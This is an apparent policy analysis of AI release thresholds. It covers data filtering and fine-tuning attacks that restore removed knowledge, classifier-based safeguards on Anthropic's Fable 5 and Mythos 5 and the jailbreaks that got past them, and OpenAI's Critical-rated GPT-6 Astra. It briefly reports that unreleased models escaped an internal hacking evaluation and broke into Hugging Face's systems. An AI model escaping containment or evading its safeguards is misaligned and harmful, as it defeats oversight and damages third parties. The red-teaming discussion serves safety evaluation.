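A capability threshold normally ignores mitigations, so it matters whether filtering training data counts as one. OpenAI has listed data filtering as a mitigation, but unlike training a model to refuse, filtering can keep it from learning a capability at all. The useful test is how much work an attacker would need to do to restore the capability. A threshold should count a capability that a jailbreak or a little retraining can restore, because the model effectively still has it. If restoring it is nearly as hard as training a new model, it's fair to say the model lacks it.

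O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on data with and without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on a standard test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

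The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps. One of the strongest of these, circuit breaking, is designed to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not improve the filtered models' performance on the biology test.

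Filtering clearly works better than the alternatives, but the filtered models were shown to resist only a fairly cheap attack. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text the models had trained on, and each attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show how a filtered model would hold up against that attacker, or how well filtering works on a model 400 times larger, about the size of K3.1 Pro.

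Supplying documents at run time is an easier way around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. When the abstract contained the answer, the filtered models could find and use it about as well as you would expect of a competent reader. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

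O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. That is a good reply when the danger is a single fact, but it's less convincing for a long project, where the model might read hundreds of papers, identify which ones conflict and work out what to try next. A filtered model lacks some knowledge, but it may keep most of its ability to reason about whatever someone gives it.

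Later work has tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text when starting from their one-billion-parameter model as when starting from a model protected by filtering alone. The attacker can still restore the knowledge, however, and medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

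Filtering may also work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from the larger ones. Whether this also holds for models trained on biological sequences was an open question. Two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained on data that excluded many viruses. The paper set out to measure how much computing it takes to restore a filtered ability in protein models of different sizes.

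A mild filter on pretraining data may not reduce a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities and no such cut. After both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. It would have been a mistake to assume that the filter made gpt-oss safer, and OpenAI avoided this by testing what the model could do after retraining.

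Moonshot's removal of security data looks more like OpenAI's filter than like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The cuts came after pretraining, when the K3 base had already learned whatever was in its original data. Hacking is also harder to filter out than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. The gains from K3 to K3.1 Pro suggest this, since the hacking score still more than doubled when Moonshot removed the security data but kept the general coding tasks.

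K3 may have lacked this kind of data by accident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's training data contained few examples because the model learned partly from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, whose classifiers block advanced hacking requests. This explanation depends on a White House adviser's allegation that Moonshot copied Claude's outputs. If this explanation is right, K3's low score in July was a poor guide to how good the model could become with more training, and a red line based on that score would have been out of date within three months.

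For K3.1 Pro, the removal seems closer to a mitigation, and a fairly weak one. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, it's closer to a real lack of capability when an attacker can do only modest retraining, and closer to a mitigation when the attacker can also supply the documents. A rule could specify the attacker's budget and tools and judge the model by the score it reaches under those conditions, without settling what "capability" means.

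The full version of a model matters too if the developer keeps it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company with closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Filtering would then work as an access control, and the company would still need to protect the unfiltered weights from theft. Moonshot presumably already has a full version to protect, since it trained one that scored 90.5%.

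### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the harm a model could enable. Marginal risk is the part of that harm that people could not already cause with other models and tools. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in previous releases, because the company would have few ways to intervene after release.

That reason seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a developer that can't fix a mistake later has more cause to worry about the total danger of what it releases. Google's framework relies on a better argument for looking at marginal risk, which is that attackers would use the equally good model that is already public.

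Moonshot made a version of this argument for K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that it wants such abilities to spread gradually so that defenders can use them too. Open weights do help defenders, because a company can use them to look for flaws in its own old code without sending that code to anyone.

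The closed models are a poor baseline because the public can use them only behind safeguards, which the company can tighten after an incident. For an attacker, K3.1 Pro adds the difference between what it can do and what they could get from a closed model despite its safeguards. That difference might be large even if the closed model is more capable with its safeguards off. OpenAI's use of a helpful-only o3 has the same limitation. It's a sensible way to place gpt-oss relative to the High threshold, but no outsider could download that version of o3.

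Other open models are the better comparison, and by Moonshot's own figures that comparison favors Moonshot. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the best open rival in its table, scored 85.7% on the same test, above the released K3.1 Pro and below the version without the cuts. The cuts therefore moved K3.1 Pro from slightly ahead of DeepSeek to slightly behind it, which matters if the rule is "don't be first". But if the test has 21 tasks, the gap is only one task in each case, which is too small to base a release decision on.

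Judging each release by its marginal risk can also lead to a bad outcome through a series of individually reasonable decisions. If the best open model scores 40 on a test with a red line at 50, and each new release scores only 3 points higher than the last, every developer can say its model added very little risk, yet the fourth release scores 52 and crosses the line. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

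Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on society's ability to cope, so a model might be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable once defenders have repaired the software it can attack. This is a more principled reason to release a model than the existence of a careless competitor, although nobody has a good way to measure society's ability to cope. The same threshold could also justify more caution. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Evidence like that should make the next developer more cautious, even if its own model adds little risk.

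Delay is one of the few safeguards that still work for open weights. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It also warned organizations about flaws in their systems before the release. None of this makes the published weights safer, but the company can still decide not to publish them at any point before the last step.

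## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: the same weights with different safeguards

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can offer the same weights to different customers with different safeguards, and can change those safeguards after release. Anthropic did both with a model it launched on June 9, 2026. It offered the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of vetted organizations as Claude Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both versions.

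### One model under two names

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, only to cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. It limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its June launch post, Anthropic said its safeguards had become robust enough for a general release.

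Fable 5's new classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. For hacking, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request. If the probe flags something, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into the same fallback.

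Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block too much. At launch, most requests to Fable about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, whether or not they concerned weapons. Even so, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted. Members of Project Glasswing got a version without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned a trusted access program for biology researchers, whose version would keep the hacking safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. The launch post describes this second version in one place as Fable 5 with safeguards removed, and in another as Mythos 5. So "Mythos 5" covers at least two sets of safeguards, and you can't tell from the name alone what the model will do for a given customer.

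Vetting users takes the place of the missing classifiers, much as the trusted-user clause in Anthropic's old policy allowed. Anthropic also keeps all traffic from both models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Which version Anthropic tested

Anthropic chose between the two configurations separately for each test in the system card. The capability results mostly describe Mythos 5 or a related helpful-only model, while the jailbreak results describe Fable 5 or a stand-in for it.

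| Test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for Firefox | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Worked in 88.4% of trials |
| Attacking a simulated company network (UK government) | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Expert trials on biological weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Large time savings, but no plan without critical gaps |
| Exercise on defending crops from an engineered disease | Final Mythos 5 | Two generalist teams beat all the specialist teams |
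| Public jailbreak competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 2 narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private jailbreak competition | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions |
| UK government jailbreak tests | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Partial success within a few days |

The Firefox test gives an idea of how much ability the safeguards hold back. The model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired consistently on these tests, which left Fable performing about as well as Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average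 of 27 turns.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. That conclusion applies to the deployed system, and the tests behind it didn't include attempts to get past the classifiers.

Much of the evidence about people who try to jailbreak the safeguards comes from tests on a different model. In the launch post, Anthropic cited an outside bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, participants spent roughly that many hours on the public competition, which used Opus 4.8. That competition had the same classifier as Fable, but its probe was trained on Opus 4.8's internal activity. A much smaller private competition used Fable. Participants in both competitions couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, but a real attacker might be able to do both.

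The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards Fable launched with, and its results are less reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

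The two configurations perform almost equally well on ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic tested both on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5's rate rose to 98.51%. The system prompt made more difference than the new classifiers, which cover too few topics to affect this test much.

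### How Anthropic worded its threshold decisions

Anthropic based its threshold decisions on Mythos 5. Fable 5 has the same weights, so a finding about what the underlying model can do applies to both.

Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model had reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, which it now calls CB-1. It decided to "treat" the model as having reached the threshold and to apply the matching protections. As with Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, Anthropic acted without first establishing that the model was dangerous.

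For new kinds of weapons (CB-2), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold, but called this a "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models. Its strongest single piece of evidence that the model does cross the threshold was the crop exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better, since generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five if all six were equally good. But the result would be surprising if specialist knowledge still gave a large advantage, which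 matters because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace a scarce specialist.

However, Anthropic cited Mythos 5's weak original ideas and poor judgment as limitations. The model often carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic still thought it could materially improve a well-funded expert team's chances of developing a new weapon, and gave this as the reason for Fable 5's broad biology classifiers.

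For hacking, Anthropic uses two tiers from a separate compliance framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods but needs people to run a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run complete operations on its own and develop new attacks. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but said it had "chosen" to add further safeguards because the model scored so well. The hacking safeguards at the center of the June dispute were therefore an extra precaution that Anthropic's own tiers did not require.

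### The June export controls

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the finding to the administration.

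At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including people in the United States and its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

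The two sides give different accounts of the days before the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. It's possible that some officials approved the launch and others objected after seeing Amazon's report.

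Over the next two weeks, more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers met with officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted.

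On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models" altogether, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Its weights were the same as on June 9, but Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique.

### What the government was regulating

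The June 12 letter restricted two products by name. In the parts that news organizations have quoted, Lutnick didn't identify a level of hacking ability that the models had reached, or distinguish between a version with classifiers and one without. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but Anthropic said he gave no specific details about it.

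Legally, this was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a particular company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick which technical evaluations the decision rested on, whether the worrying capability was unique to these models, and what would get the requirement lifted. In July, the official in charge of export controls told another group of lawmakers that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

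Officials gave reporters several explanations that imply different red lines. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos", although Anthropic's account and most later ones concern Fable. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security had been hardened (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That reason would apply to the underlying model however good its classifiers were. Sacks, by contrast, wanted the controls lifted as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak, which implies that the problem was the safeguards. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

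A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the hacking safeguards lifted. Semafor reported a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If that is why, the government sent one letter about two separate concerns, Fable's classifiers and Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users.

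Reddie asks whether the government was controlling the weights or access to the models' abilities. The weights of models like these normally stay on American servers, so a foreign customer doesn't receive the technology. But giving a foreign national access can count as a "deemed export" even inside the United States. The letters used that term, which suggests the government was regulating access. If so, the safeguards ought to matter, because a Fable user whose request triggers a classifier gets Opus 4.8's abilities instead. The June 12 letter made no allowance for the safeguards.

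The order in which the models returned is the best clue to what the government cared about in practice. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Lutnick was satisfied with the list of people who could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his June 26 letter said the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards. Fable 5 came back once Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers. In both cases, the government seems to have judged the deployed system, including its users, even though it had restricted the underlying model under both names. This is an inference from what officials did, since none of the quoted passages set out such a test.

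### Whether a bypass turns Fable 5 into Mythos 5

The government's argument starts from the shared weights. Only safeguards separate a Fable user from a Mythos user, so a user who defeats them has Mythos 5. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic's documents partly support this argument. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and AISI had made progress toward one before the launch.

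Anthropic replied that the reported bypass was narrow. When it gave the same code to weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, they could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research, said the model had done the routine work that defenders need from it. Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the reported bypass wasn't a jailbreak and that the system was working as intended.

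Part of the disagreement arises because Anthropic set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin defeats a safeguard without releasing anything dangerous, and Anthropic placed all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June in that category. But the company had told the public that Fable wouldn't do this kind of work, so officials were understandably alarmed when it did.

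How much a bypass of the classifiers raises the Firefox success rate depends on which tasks it works on. Suppose that requests which trigger the classifiers have Opus 4.8's 8.8% success rate, and requests that bypass them have Mythos 5's 88.4%. If a bypass works on one task in twenty, the average success rate rises to 0.05 × 88.4 + 0.95 × 8.8, or about 13%. With a universal bypass, it rises to 88.4%. With a bypass that works only on tasks Opus 4.8 can already do, it stays at 8.8%. The officials' argument is about a universal bypass, but the evidence Anthropic published about Amazon's report fits the last, harmless kind.

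On that evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular bypass. But its tests show only that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not how much more someone could have obtained by pushing the technique further. One of Anthropic's outside testers, Trajectory Labs, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 behind Fable-like safeguards, although adapting the method to the launch safeguards took five days.

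The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also made Fable block more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that the US government's testing center, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, argued in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington policy institute CSIS, that no technical fix is permanent or foolproof. He correctly predicted that Anthropic would probably add protections until the government was satisfied, and warned that overly strict controls push foreign buyers toward other countries' technology.

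The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would presumably score low on the first, because weaker models could match its results. A government could use a scale like this to specify in advance which kind of jailbreak would make it treat Fable as Mythos. Someone other than the developer would still need to do the scoring.

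### Safeguards that change after the decision

The system card describes Fable's safeguards as they stood in early June. Anthropic warned that it updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and called its results for Fable a "point-in-time snapshot". The safeguards first changed within two days of the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Same weights as before? |
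|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Fable 5's safeguard against building rival frontier models now hands requests to an Opus model | Yes |
| July 1 | New hacking classifier for Fable 5 | Yes |
| August | Looser biology safeguards for Fable 5 | Yes |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No |
| November | Fable 5.2, with roughly 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | No |

The August change is the clearest example of safeguards changing while the weights stay fixed. Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the biology safeguards, which were blocking a great deal of legitimate research. The change gave the public access to more of the model's existing biology capabilities without adding new ones.

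Anthropic also released version 5.1 as two configurations of one model, so a benchmark gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reflects the safeguards rather than a difference in what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results for Fable with the safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, so Fable's score on a biology benchmark could rise just because a classifier had become more permissive. The Mythos scores are therefore the better ones for tracking dangerous capability, while Fable's are better for tracking what the public can do with the model.

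The 55% figure for Fable 5.2 is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. Suppose that Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were dangerous. Fable 5.2 would block about 450. If Anthropic had made the classifier more precise, those might include all 100 dangerous requests and only 350 harmless ones. If it had only raised the threshold for blocking, they might include 45 dangerous requests and 405 harmless ones, which would let 55 dangerous requests through. The model also changed between the two versions, so even a perfect comparison of the safeguards wouldn't show how the overall risk had changed.

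Fable's abilities can also change when Anthropic improves a different model. According to the system card, flagged requests in the apps go to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 captured 40% of the available goals and Mythos 5 captured 78%. The later Opus 5.5 has a higher published score than either, although the test conditions may have differed. If Anthropic keeps sending flagged requests to its newest Opus model, the fallback could eventually be better at hacking than the model it replaces for those requests. The protection would then depend on the Opus model's own safeguards.

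### When a change in safeguards should reopen a decision

Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Changing a classifier setting doesn't make the model more capable, so that change can't trigger the requirement. Anthropic may still publish an analysis voluntarily, and its periodic Risk Reports cover mitigations, but the reports come out only every three to six months, and Fable 5's safeguards changed at least three times in its first three months.

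This is reasonable for the capability thresholds. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 on hacking with the safeguards off and on biology partly with a helpful-only version, so loosening Fable's classifiers can't make those findings out of date. Better elicitation could, but that is a separate reason to test again.

The decision to release Fable 5 is different, because it depended on the safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold and cited the new biology classifiers as a significant reduction in the risk. Anthropic loosened those classifiers in August, which changed one of its reasons for considering the release acceptable. Loosening them may well have been justified, since the original classifiers blocked requests about most of biology, many of them harmless. But the June assessment can't establish that, because it describes the stricter classifiers.

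After the export controls, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new frontier models and their safeguards. It also promised to share any new safeguards it builds in response to a significant jailbreak so that others can test them. Neither promise specifically covers Anthropic relaxing a safeguard between launches, which is when outside testing would be most useful.

A full risk report for every classifier update would be impractical, and it would discourage Anthropic from fixing false positives. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks after each change would take less work. Anthropic already has an automated attacker that gets 400 turns to make a model complete short hacking tasks, and can rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocks it. At launch, the attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic could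 commit to reopening the release decision if Fable's figure rose above, say, 10%. It would need a similar test for biology, where it loosened the safeguards in August.

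## GPT-6 Astra: released after crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, after putting the underlying model in the lower of its two tiers for hacking ability. Three months later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, which is the top level of its own scale. The release began two days after the company confirmed the rating. OpenAI had never quite promised to treat "Critical" as "too dangerous to release", though the release looks like a broken promise to anyone who reads the word that way. Its current rules are stricter about training a Critical model than about releasing one.

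### Events from July to September 2026

In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI then paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its research computers.

Astra had no part in the break-in, but its own test results soon caused alarm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

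According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the two-week pause followed the break-in, and smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28. The pause was not a consequence of Astra's rating, though it is easy to mistake for one because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, discusses it alongside both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

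On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and, in the same post, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. The Indian Express reports that a limited set of organizations got access on September 3 and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow over the next few days.

### The version behind the rating

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. ("Hardened" means that the target has strong defenses of its own.)

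The Indian Express reports that the benchmark scores came from Astra without production safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says the same kind of results reflect Daybreak Blue access, a configuration for approved defenders that removes many but not all restrictions. The two descriptions don't quite match. The system card mentions a helpful-only version for some of the biology tests but not for the hacking tests.

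This matters less than it would have for a lower rating, because if a version with some restrictions can cross the line, a version with none presumably can too. The version matters much more when a company wants to show that a model is below the line, as OpenAI did for biology. It rated Astra High but not Critical there, after testing a helpful-only model as well as the main one. One test measured how well the models predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve alongside its host. Lower scores are better, and the threshold was 9.40. The helpful-only model scored 12.58 and the main model 13.13. Neither model reached the thresholds on the other tests OpenAI now uses for Critical biology.

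The hacking results, from OpenAI and outside testers, show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting known browser flaws) | 100% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how software functions without its source code, best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's own systems) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
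| FrontierCyber (attacks on real software and hardware) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (long hacking operations) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The benchmark contains 869 known vulnerabilities and gives no credit for partly working exploits. Astra scored higher than Sol on this benchmark too.

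Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because the model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one full success to earn full marks. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ends. Astra also did much better than Sol on that test, during which it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

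The expert-led tests are the strongest evidence for the rating because they most resemble the definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, ordinary research tools, and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realized this copy lacked some of the defenses in the public release, so they asked Astra to try the official version, and it broke out of that after another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

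Two targets are hardly "many", though. Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. On a strict reading, the published evidence comes close to meeting the first condition but doesn't clearly meet it. OpenAI was still right to use the rating, because each expert-led test took many hours of supervised work, the scores are lower bounds, and waiting for break-ins on "many" systems would mean applying the rule too late.

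### What different customers get

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse most offensive hacking requests and added several layers of monitoring. One set of detectors monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check assesses whether it's harmful. Another system sorts conversations by topic and passes suspicious ones to a separate reasoning model, which can block the answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it gives users it considers high-risk a version of Astra that refuses a wider range of requests.

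Ordinary users can ask Astra to review code for security problems, but not to write a working exploit that proves a flaw is real. On OpenAI's test of requests for such exploits, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4%, compared with 5% for the standard version of Sol, a less capable model.

With Daybreak Blue, the access given to approved defenders, Astra completed 92% of the same requests, and 76.9% of requests to simulate attacks on a customer's own systems, up from 7.4%. It still fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced hacking requests. Blue wasn't generally available at first, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities. This arrangement, in which vetting replaces some of the filters, is much the same as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.

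OpenAI added a less restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company built it to find and exploit flaws and gave it to selected customers in a separate tier called Daybreak Red. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra have the same Critical rating, although anyone with a ChatGPT subscription can use Astra and only vetted security teams can use GPT-6 Cyber. The rating describes what a model can do, so it doesn't show how much of that capability a customer can use.

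### The evidence on safeguards

OpenAI had to show separately that these protections were good enough, both against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own.

The clearest figure on misuse is for the model alone, with the outside filters off. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get around refusals on hacking, while Sol refused 59%. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so the result isn't just memorization. But about one prompt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, leaving many for the outside filters to block.

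OpenAI's evidence on the full system comes mainly from failed attacks. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer produced successful exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's own search for new methods did find some that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialized processors. Four private security firms, which knew more about the filters than a normal customer would, then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The firms may still have found weaker ones, because the criteria require a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help and rate its severity partly by how much of its ability the model keeps.

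This evidence is less convincing than the evidence on capability, because one working exploit proves that Astra can write an exploit, while a thousand failed jailbreaks don't prove that none will succeed. The next attacker may have more time or a better idea. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them hard to find, but it doesn't publish how hard they need to be.

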